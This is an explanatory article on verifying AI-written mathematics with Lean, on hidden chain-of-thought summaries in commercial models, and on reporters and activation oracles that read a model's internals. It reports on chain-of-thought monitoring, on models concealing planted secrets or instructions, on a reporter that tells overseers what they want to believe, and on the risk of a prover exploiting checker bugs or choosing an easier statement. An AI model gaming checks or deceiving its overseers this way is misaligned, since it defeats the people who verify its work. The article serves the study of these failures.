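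The problem concerns factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The theorem takes any constants C₁, C₂ and ε, with 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < ½. It states that there are infinitely many whole-number triples a, b, n for which

a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!

where a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, and a + b exceeds n by between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

Setting a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m turns the condition into one about binomial coefficients, the numbers in Pascal's triangle: C(m + k, k) must divide C(2m, m). Kummer proved that the exponent of the highest power of a prime p dividing C(2m, m) is the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, adding 5 to itself in base 2 takes two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. The proof uses a counting argument to show that at least one m in a range has enough carries for every small prime and avoids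 a few cases that would need more.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro cracks an Erdos problem on its own* dates the English proof to January 4 and reports minor flaws in it. Aristotle then translated the proof into Lean. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks each step, rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the translation must have repaired or avoided every flaw that mattered. In the Hacker News discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a Harmonic employee explained that an English proof can guide Aristotle. But Aristotle can also find proofs itself, so its output doesn't have to follow the English argument line by line.

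People didn't have to check the logic of the Lean proof by hand, but they did have to decide exactly what the problem was. It has to require that a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n. Otherwise, setting a = n and choosing b between C₁ log n and C₂ log n makes both sides of the divisibility condition equal to n! b!, and the kernel would accept that proof too. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 Pro had proved a tightened version of the problem after some initial feedback. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that this version was faithful to the original question and that the model had not simply retrieved an existing solution.

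Sothanaphan then translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it. Readers can learn from this version why the theorem is true, but it is poor evidence of how the model found the proof, because it is two translations removed from GPT-5.2 Pro's original.

An earlier case shows that a formal proof can be valid but prove a different statement from the one intended. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean without a separate model's proof to work from. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to check that the formal statement was correct. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, later agreed that it had solved a version of the problem but not the one in the original paper, which remained open. Rechecking the proof would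 not have revealed the mismatch.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were formalizing proofs far faster than people could. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced that September, took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of Lean.

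On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

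OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal frontier model but doesn't identify the system that wrote the Lean code. The same model could have written both the proofs and the code, or a separate translator could have worked from the finished manuscripts. The release is therefore good evidence that AI can formalize research mathematics in bulk, but not that a separate translator did so here.

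OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalization catches errors. If errors were equally common in manuscripts with and without code, three flawed manuscripts would all lack code by chance about one time in six. A better reason to expect fewer errors in the formalized results is that Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

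A manuscript can also have Lean code without having a formal proof of its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the manuscript's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

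OpenAI published 10 summaries of the model's reasoning alongside the manuscripts. For each of ten earlier results, it had provided a Lean proof and a walkthrough of the model's chain of thought, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Only the walkthrough is meant to describe how the model found the result, and the Lean proof supports the theorem even if that description is inaccurate.

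### Why the author of a proof stops mattering

The argument for trusting a formal proof from an untrusted translator depends on a property of the kernel:

*For every statement S and every file p, if the kernel accepts p as a proof of S, then S follows from Lean's axioms.*

This is soundness in the strict sense, and it covers every possible file, including one from a translator that is trying to deceive. The reasoning then has three steps:

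1. The kernel accepts p only if every step applies one of the permitted rules to axioms or to results it has already checked.
2. Each rule yields only consequences of what came before, so the last line, S, follows from the axioms.
3. The author of p appears nowhere in this argument, so learning who or what wrote it cannot make the conclusion less certain.

For the statement 36 + 59 = 95, the Lean proof can be a single line that has the kernel calculate the sum. The kernel accepts this proof however the solver reached 95, whether by carrying a 1, combining an estimate near 92 with a final digit, or finding the answer on a website. No Lean file can prove that the sum is 97, however persuasive its comments are. A learned verifier, like the one in OpenAI's 2024 experiment, offers no such guarantee, because another model can search for wrong solutions that it accepts.

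Rejection is much less informative than acceptance, because a manuscript without a formal proof may still be correct. A correct argument fails if the translator can't express it in Lean, if the proof needs definitions that nobody has formalized, or if the computer runs out of memory. When Anthropic asked the Xena guide's author to look at its code for Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer could not compile it, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A more capable translator can improve completeness, but soundness depends only on the checker.

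Lean's acceptance also supports only the theorem, not the English proof. The one-line Lean proof for 95 is valid even if the solver's written argument reaches 95 through two errors that cancel out. With a long research paper, a translator could replace a broken lemma with a correct one without saying so, and readers who see that "the proof is checked in Lean" might wrongly assume that the paper's own lemma was sound.

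The kernel is still software, and AI systems have become good at finding bugs in it. Lean's developers fixed flaws in the kernel in August 2026, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the precautions that followed. A single command can now recheck a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, meaning nobody could use it to prove a contradiction. Anthropic's Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof under close human supervision, so the argument about authorship applies to the checker too.

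The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the reasoning slightly circular, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also undermine the proof's guarantee. The developers produced another version in Rust because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both compilers. An error is still possible, but a false theorem would have to get past several programs with different weaknesses.

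Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might look for a kernel bug to exploit instead of proving the result. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never seeing an AI agent try this without being told to. Breitner, who created con-leche, also describes how mathematicians used it that November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Users can also be misled more simply, because Lean lets an author leave a placeholder where a proof should be or add an axiom that assumes the result. Both are useful during development. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a careful user checks that list before relying on AI-written code.

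### Whether the statement is the right one

Because the kernel checks the proof, people only have to check the statement. The statement that 36 + 59 = 95 takes a single line, but a statement in research mathematics may rest on thousands of lines of definitions.

Xena gives an example of a faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. This mistake would be annoying but fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof will compile. For example, a translator that required a, b and c to be positive but also required n to be a multiple of 4 could complete the proof with an argument Fermat knew.

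For larger theorems, even experts may struggle to check the statement. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean, including about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the classification's 26 exceptional groups, and thought the proof's existence was by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

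That evidence is fairly strong, because if the list omitted a group or defined one incorrectly, the theorem would probably be false and the proof would fail. But this works only when a small mistake would make the theorem false. An extra or missing condition can instead leave a theorem true but weaker. Problem 728, for example, would be trivial without its limits on a and b.

Having someone other than the translator write the statement, and finalizing it before the translator begins, can reduce the risk, because a translator that chooses its own statement can succeed by choosing an easy one. Shared libraries of definitions also help, since errors tend to surface when many people use them. Hales puts the main library, mathlib, at over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, from more than 700 contributors. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026)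 support a large formalization effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

### Whether anyone understands the proof

A computer can check a proof of 13 million lines, but no person could read it. On a smaller scale, people had already checked a proof without fully understanding it. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized a difficult theorem of Peter Scholze's this way, and even simplified the proof.

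Some mathematicians think AI developers undervalue understanding. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) signed and posted. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught. The medalists worry that companies announce solutions too quickly for anyone to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could harm the field.

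Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so, to those who mainly want to understand. He considers both attitudes legitimate and did not want to tell a large group of mathematicians, including himself, that their attitude was wrong.

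Proofs and Prompts published two other replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood, so formally verified machine proofs add to their tools. M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results but pointed out that universities and journals had rewarded output long before AI became good at producing it.

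Nguyen's argument works well for someone who needs a theorem only as a step in another proof, but less well for someone who hopes to reuse the method, because a certificate may not reveal it. Understanding also affects whether people ask the right question. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Similarly, someone who doesn't understand the subject well can't tell whether a definition in a formal statement has a subtle flaw.

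A system could therefore use a second explainer to turn the checked proof into an explanation people can learn from, as Sothanaphan did for problem 728. This explainer wouldn't need to convince anyone that the theorem is true, because the kernel has already checked the proof. It could leave out routine steps that a skeptical reader would demand, and its developers could judge it by what readers learned. A mistake in its text could still mislead readers about why the theorem is true, but wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem itself.

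### When the translator solves the problem again

A translator's output may depend less on its input than the name suggests. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied a related arrangement in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. Their language models each received a problem, such as finding a time when several people could meet, rather than a finished solution to translate. The model had to state the problem correctly in a program that would search for the answer, and the program or an external solver was supposed to solve it.

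The models often solved the problem themselves anyway. The researchers examined 2,000 attempts by three open models on scheduling, travel planning, logic puzzles and block stacking. In 85% of the attempts, the model did some of the solver's work in its chain of thought by trying out or eliminating possible values. These passages made up 24% of all the reasoning tokens. In 77% of the attempts, they alone contained a complete answer before the program existed.

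Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took at least part of it from the chain of thought. The table shows how this affected the programs when the chain of thought had the wrong answer.

| How the program got its answer | Programs | Correct when the earlier answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the earlier answer without computing it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
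| Computed it, but with some earlier decisions built in | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searched in an order that favoured the earlier answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searched independently | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

Independent programs could recover from a mistake in the chain of thought, but 37 of the 84 printed the same wrong answer. When the earlier answer was right, testing only the output could not distinguish a program that searched for the answer from one that just printed it, and all 26 programs that printed a correct earlier answer passed.

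A Lean translator cannot pass on a wrong answer in this way, because the kernel requires a proof. A program that just prints a meeting time doesn't show that the time suits everyone, though a separate check against the calendars could. Amonkar and colleagues note that for problems with no such check, a program with a copied answer may be no easier to verify than an ordinary chain of thought.

The tendency to solve the problem again may carry over to formalization. A capable translator could make little use of the solver's English proof, prove the theorem a different way, and write that proof in Lean. The result would be correct, but the compute used for the English proof would be partly wasted, and the formal proof would be no evidence that the English one was valid. Amonkar and colleagues did not test theorem proving, so their percentages don't show how often this would happen.

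Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the information they needed to solve it worked much better. In the scheduling and travel tasks, the researchers replaced names, times and places with placeholders and gave the real values only to the finished program. The tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, with no loss of accuracy.

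A Lean translator needs to see the theorem, so developers can't hide the problem from it. They could instead test whether it uses the solver's proof by comparing how often it succeeds with that proof and with the theorem alone. They could also replace an essential step in the English proof with a wrong one. A translator following the argument would fail at that step or report the gap, while one solving the problem itself might still produce a valid Lean proof.

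## Summaries of hidden reasoning in commercial products

Many people already use a version of the split between solver and explainer. When they ask ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini a hard question, the model may reason for thousands of tokens before it answers. The company withholds that reasoning and shows the user at most a summary.

The solver writes the answer itself and can include a derivation for the user to check. The summary is supposed to describe what the solver did before answering, so it needs something close to process faithfulness, whereas the KAIST translator only had to produce a convincing argument for its solver's answer. There is very little published evidence on how accurate commercial summaries are.

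### What each company shows

OpenAI began withholding raw reasoning in September 2024 with its model o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives several reasons. The company wanted to monitor the chain of thought, for example to detect a model manipulating its user. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. But it did not want users to see the unaligned text that might result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison interpreted competitive advantage as preventing rivals from training their own models on the reasoning.

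According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw text. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return a summary only if the developer asks for one. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the raw text is "preventing misuse". Several of its models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and these refusals are labeled "reasoning_extraction", so the misuse probably includes copying.

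Google's developer guide for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, *Gemini thinking*, describes much the same arrangement, with summaries off by default. In *Massive Regression*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, developers complained that the raw reasoning had disappeared from AI Studio, the company's site for trying out models. A Google employee replied that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, so summaries made a better product there. The employee also thought developers' requests for the raw reasoning were reasonable, and could imagine access to it becoming essential as models do more of their work while reasoning.

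All three companies charge for the hidden tokens.

### What the summarizer has to do

Anthropic's summaries are written by a different model from the one the customer chose. OpenAI also uses a separate summarizer, while Google's guide does not identify which model writes its summaries. None of the three appears to have published the summarizer's full instructions. Anthropic says only that summarization preserves the key ideas with little added delay, and AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon, adds that the summarizer's prompt may change. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O* describes summaries that organize the raw thoughts under headers, with key details and the model's actions, such as using a tool. OpenAI has had "concise" and "detailed" summarizers for different models, according to a passage of its guide quoted in the forum thread *'concise'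 reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

These descriptions cover length, layout and speed. Kim and Lee published the reward they used to train their translator, but no company is known to have published a training reward for the accuracy of a summary.

A summary can still contain a proof. Anthropic's guide has an example in which Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary reads:

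- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each remainder becomes the next divisor, and the last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. Anyone who knows the method can check this in a few seconds. The summary "I used Euclid's algorithm and got 21" would be just as accurate, but it would prove nothing. A summarizer has to leave out most of the steps in a long chain of thought, and its developers have no particular reason to make it keep those a skeptical reader needs.

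This arrangement protects the solver's accuracy even better than the KAIST system does. The user gets the answer directly from the solver, so a bad summary can't change it. Anthropic's solver never receives the summary, and the Google employee called Gemini's summaries "purely cosmetic" for the same reason.

### Open models

In January 2025, DeepSeek instead let users read DeepSeek-R1's whole chain of thought, with no second model rewriting and possibly distorting it. To make the text more readable, DeepSeek had rewarded the solver itself for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

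But the reward addressed only one obstacle to reading, since a chain of thought entirely in English can still skip steps or digress. The reward also put some pressure, however mild, on the reasoning itself, which a separate summarizer avoids.

Later open models also make their reasoning available. Amonkar and colleagues could study complete chains of thought from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI lets anyone read the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, but not that of its commercial models.

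Few people would want to read all of a model's reasoning. On the scheduling and puzzle problems in that study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 26,572 tokens of reasoning per problem, compared with 15,310 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1,892 for GPT-OSS-120B. The DeepSeek figure is roughly 20,000 words, which would take more than an hour to read. Users of open models may well want a summary too, but they can choose the summarizer and check any doubtful sentence against the original reasoning.

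### How accurate the summaries are

A February 2025 news report, *openai now reveals more of its o3 mini models thought process*, describes OpenAI's first summaries as "at times erroneous". In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer reported that an August 2025 response from OpenAI's o3 contained 12 empty summaries.

Few measurements have been published. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of summaries with the hidden reasoning, which the researchers recovered by getting past the companies' protections. They used problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and kept only recovered texts whose length was within 5% of the length the company had reported. This left 18 chains of thought from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers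 used AI models to find suspicious cases, then read every summary alongside the reasoning it summarized.

In 9 of the 18 Opus cases, the hidden reasoning gave the answer before deriving it. A user would probably want to know this, since it suggests that the model remembered the problem or guessed. The summaries reflected this fairly well, also giving the answer first in eight of the nine cases.

The ninth case was a geometry problem with the answer 293. As printed in the paper, its summary also opens with the answer, but Claude's next sentence, "Let me verify by computing", became "Let me set up coordinates". The calculation that follows is almost identical in both texts, so the summary is just as useful for checking 293. However, a reader could easily think the calculation produced the answer, when Claude had used it to confirm an answer it already had.

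Another summary presented a guess as a fact. The task was to find the area of a region in the form a√b and give the sum a + b. Claude started with the answer 510, guessed with a question mark that the area was 225√3/2, then abandoned the guess and calculated the correct area, 507√3. The summary omitted the question mark and gave 225√3/2 as a result, shortly before giving the correct area.

The worst example came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In its hidden reasoning, the model counted 1,920 favourable ways of pairing twelve letters out of 10,395, which gives a probability of 128/693 and an answer of 821. The summary contained no mathematics. It covered only the end of the reasoning, where the model was thinking about how to format its reply, and described a step-by-step approach as "a great way to clarify things".

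The researchers think these errors are consistent with a weaker model summarizing a stronger one. Timing may also contribute. Anthropic says its summaries can stream as they arrive, so its summarizer probably has to describe some ideas before the solver has tested them. The raw text can also be hard to understand. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes compressed, alien-looking language as widespread in the reasoning of GPT models, and the letter-pairing text includes fragments such as "gcd no. m+n821". A summarizer has to decipher such text as well as shorten it.

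The paper describes individual faults but doesn't count how many of the 33 summaries had one, so it gives no error rate. School contest problems with well-known answers are also an unusual sample. The paper reports that on programming problems the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary, but this alone doesn't make the summaries faulty, because a good summary is supposed to be shorter.

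Ratings of a different summarizer come closer to measuring how often summaries are inaccurate. *R3* (2025), a paper about models that score other models' answers, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to shorten long chains of thought and had people rate the results from 1 to 3. A 3 meant that the summary accurately kept every core step, a 2 allowed minor omissions, and a 1 meant that it omitted key reasoning or introduced faulty logic. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 3.0, and the set averaging 2.6 had a spread of 0.8. If that is a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of that set's ratings must have been 1s, because a mixture of 2s and 3s with the same average would have a spread of only about 0.5. A summarizer like this may be accurate most of the time and occasionally quite misleading.

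Asking the solver to summarize its own work may not help. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the 24 game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The model tried many combinations, but when the researchers asked it to summarize all its attempts, it listed only a small subset. They point out that training had rewarded the model for its final result, not for an accurate history of the search.

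### Why outsiders cannot measure it

A researcher needs the full text of a model's reasoning to measure what a summary omits. Amonkar and colleagues excluded closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini from their study because those models return at most a summary of their reasoning. Application developers can keep the encrypted copy of the reasoning that the companies return for use in later requests, but they can't read it.

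Researchers could test summarizers on the reasoning of open models. They would learn how well a given model summarizes in general, but not how well Anthropic's summarizer, with its unpublished prompt, summarizes Claude's reasoning. Even a good measurement of a commercial product could soon be out of date, because the company can change the summarizer's prompt without changing the solver.

The companies have both the hidden reasoning and its summaries, so they could easily measure how much the summaries lose. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations of how well a second model, the monitor, detects things such as cheating or reliance on a hint. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs. No monitor read a summary instead. If OpenAI ran the evaluations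 with summaries in place of the chain of thought, any drop in the monitor's performance would show how much of the relevant information its summarizer loses.

### Whether to hide the reasoning

The safety case for summaries is that they give a developer less reason to train the solver's raw text to look polite or tidy, since users never see it. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to avoid the same training pressure. The developer can then read the unaltered text for signs of trouble, which OpenAI's results suggest is very useful.

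This argument supports leaving the chain of thought untrained, but a company could do that and still publish it. Hiding it helps only if publication would create pressure to clean it up. That pressure seems likely for a consumer product, where an embarrassing passage would soon reach the newspapers, but less likely when the reader is a developer who has asked for the raw text and knows what it is.

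The argument against summaries is that users can't check them. A reader can compare a translator's proof with the solver's text, or use a proof checker instead, but can do neither with a commercial summary. This matters most when someone asks for advice and wants to know what influenced the model, because they can't tell whether a fluent summary has left out the important consideration.

Users can't easily get around this by asking the model directly. OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The monitors improved less when they saw only the models' replies than when they also saw the reasoning behind them. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers, which are what users normally get, but revealed more in their chains of thought.

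A summary that kept every important step of the hidden reasoning would help users, but it would also be good training material for a rival's model, so a company that fears copying has a reason to leave steps out. The company could still let an outside auditor compare a random sample of summaries with the hidden reasoning and publish the error rate. This would at least tell users how often the summaries mislead, without giving rivals anything to train on.

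## Explainers that read the solver's internal activations

Translators and summarizers can report only what the solver wrote down. An explainer that reads the solver's activations could also reveal unwritten steps, such as Claude's rough total near 92. But developers need to know which of the explainer's answers are true in order to train it, and they usually want to ask it about things they can't find out any other way.

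### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using an imagined AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system's *predictor* takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions that lead to footage they would approve of.

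Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One such plan might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond safely in place, and then take the diamond. The predicted footage would look fine, but a predictor that gets this footage right has probably represented the screen in its activations, because the screen is why the camera shows a diamond. To extract this information, the researchers propose adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

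The simplest way to train the reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer honestly when they aren't. This training could produce either of two very different reporters:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor's activations represent about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes the predicted footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

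Here is how each would answer the question about the pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

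Training includes only cases like those in the top two rows, where people's beliefs are true. The reporters give the same answers in these cases, so they get the same score. If people mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistake.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can describe any plausible situation in which it would still produce a dishonest reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show only that a remedy could fail, not that it usually would.

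One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong.

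The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, but it would miss an attack that depends on something no person understands, such as an unknown property of transistors that lets an attacker corrupt the computer's memory.

Another remedy is to penalize reporters for using a lot of computation. The human simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of the scene to answer one question, while the direct translator may only need to look up something the predictor has already computed.

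This could fail if the predictor is very large. Finding the diamond in its activations might take more computation as the predictor grows, while simulating a person need not. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, for example, guessing what a person would believe could take less computation than working out which atoms were the diamond. The researchers were more hopeful about this remedy than about better labels, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work. They left open whether harder training questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

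### What this means for a solver and its explainer

The predictor corresponds to a solver, and the reporter to an explainer. Suppose an explainer is rewarded for persuading a checker. It could learn to describe what the solver computed, or to say what the checker finds plausible. Both strategies produce the same explanation if the solver added in columns. But if the solver combined a rough total with a final digit, a checker who knows only column addition will prefer the false explanation that the solver carried the 1.

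This is worse than the vault case, where the training labels are at least true, because rewarding the explainer for persuasion favours the plausible account over the true one whenever they differ.

The vault also offers no proof that a verifier could check instead, so the person has to rely on the report itself.

An honest reporter would still not provide everything that process faithfulness requires, because it could truthfully say that the diamond is gone without explaining how the predictor worked that out. Researchers who build explainers for activations ask both whether an explainer truthfully reports what the model knows and whether it explains how the model worked that out. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

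### How an activation oracle works

Many current systems build on LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, they made their training data by giving a language model a prompt designed to produce some attribute, recording its activations, and pairing these with a question and an answer about the attribute. For example, the prompt might tell the model to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about its tone. Another language model wrote the prompts, questions and answers, so the correct answers were known in advance. A separate explainer then learned to answer the questions from the activations.

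In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this to a much wider range of questions. Their oracle starts as a copy of the solver, and they train it with LoRA and keep the solver fixed.

Suppose the solver has read a film review and the researchers want to ask about three of the review's tokens. They record the solver's activation for each token at, say, layer 18. Each activation is a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?", but not the review itself.

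After the second layer of the oracle, a program adds one recorded activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the solver, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so activations from different layers enter the oracle at a similar strength. The oracle then runs as normal and writes its answer.

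Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- The LatentQA questions about how a prompt had told the solver to behave.
- Yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true.
- Passages in which the oracle sees activations from up to 20 tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

The passages need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

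This is much like the simplest plan for the vault, since the oracle trains on questions with known answers and then has to answer others. An oracle can also do something close to what the human simulator does, which researchers call *text inversion*. It reconstructs the text that the solver was reading and answers as any reader of that text would. On a question about a film review, training rewards this as much as reporting the solver's own assessment, because both work equally well.

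### Testing it on planted secrets

To rule out text inversion, researchers can ask the explainer about something that the solver has learned but that isn't in its current input. Karvonen and colleagues used solvers with secrets that other researchers had trained into them. In the game *Taboo*, each of 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, not from any version with a secret.

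The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the solver's internals. In another test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed encoded instructions while concealing them. The oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

These results are good for a method that needs only one question, but methods that use only the solver's written output were sometimes better. The best of these, which has the solver complete a sentence such as "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. The training recipe also matters a lot. On the remaining task, inferring the gender a solver assumed its user to be, an oracle trained only on LatentQA data scored 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the next best.

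A further test used 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, sport, drink and so on. The researchers trained solvers on 500 short texts about each person, then recorded the solvers' activations on a prompt that gave only the person's name. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies of the models. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly, but the additional kinds of training data made no clear difference to its accuracy.

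The solvers themselves answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so asking them directly worked far better than using the oracle. But some of the oracle's failures may stem from the solvers. They did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that their activations may not have represented the facts very robustly.

Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often guesses wrong and usually answers anyway because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. When Anthropic researchers asked one of their own oracles about a solver's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up a story about users choosing memorable brand names.

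Other groups have had mixed success with these methods. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an oracle trained with the published recipe scored between 84% and 92.5% on kinds of classification it wasn't trained on, where chance was 50%. But *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports failing to reproduce the original LatentQA system from its released code.

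### Making the oracle more reliable

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute some of the oracle's made-up answers to the LatentQA training questions. Many of these ask about prompt details that the activations may not contain, so the oracle learns to guess. They replaced these questions with ones about the solver's own reasoning. A language model split a chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle then had to answer it from the first part's activations.

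This change raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where 0 is chance. Reading several layers at once, along with a few smaller changes, raised it to 0.435. They call the gain in capability marginal but found the new oracle much less vague.

A simple way to catch guesses is to ask the same question repeatedly. On *Taboo*, with activations from a single token, the original kind of oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had one. This may suit an auditor who needs a few reliable leads, but it would frustrate a user who wants an explanation of each answer.

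They also point out that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought. An oracle is most useful where the solver does a lot of computation that it doesn't write down.

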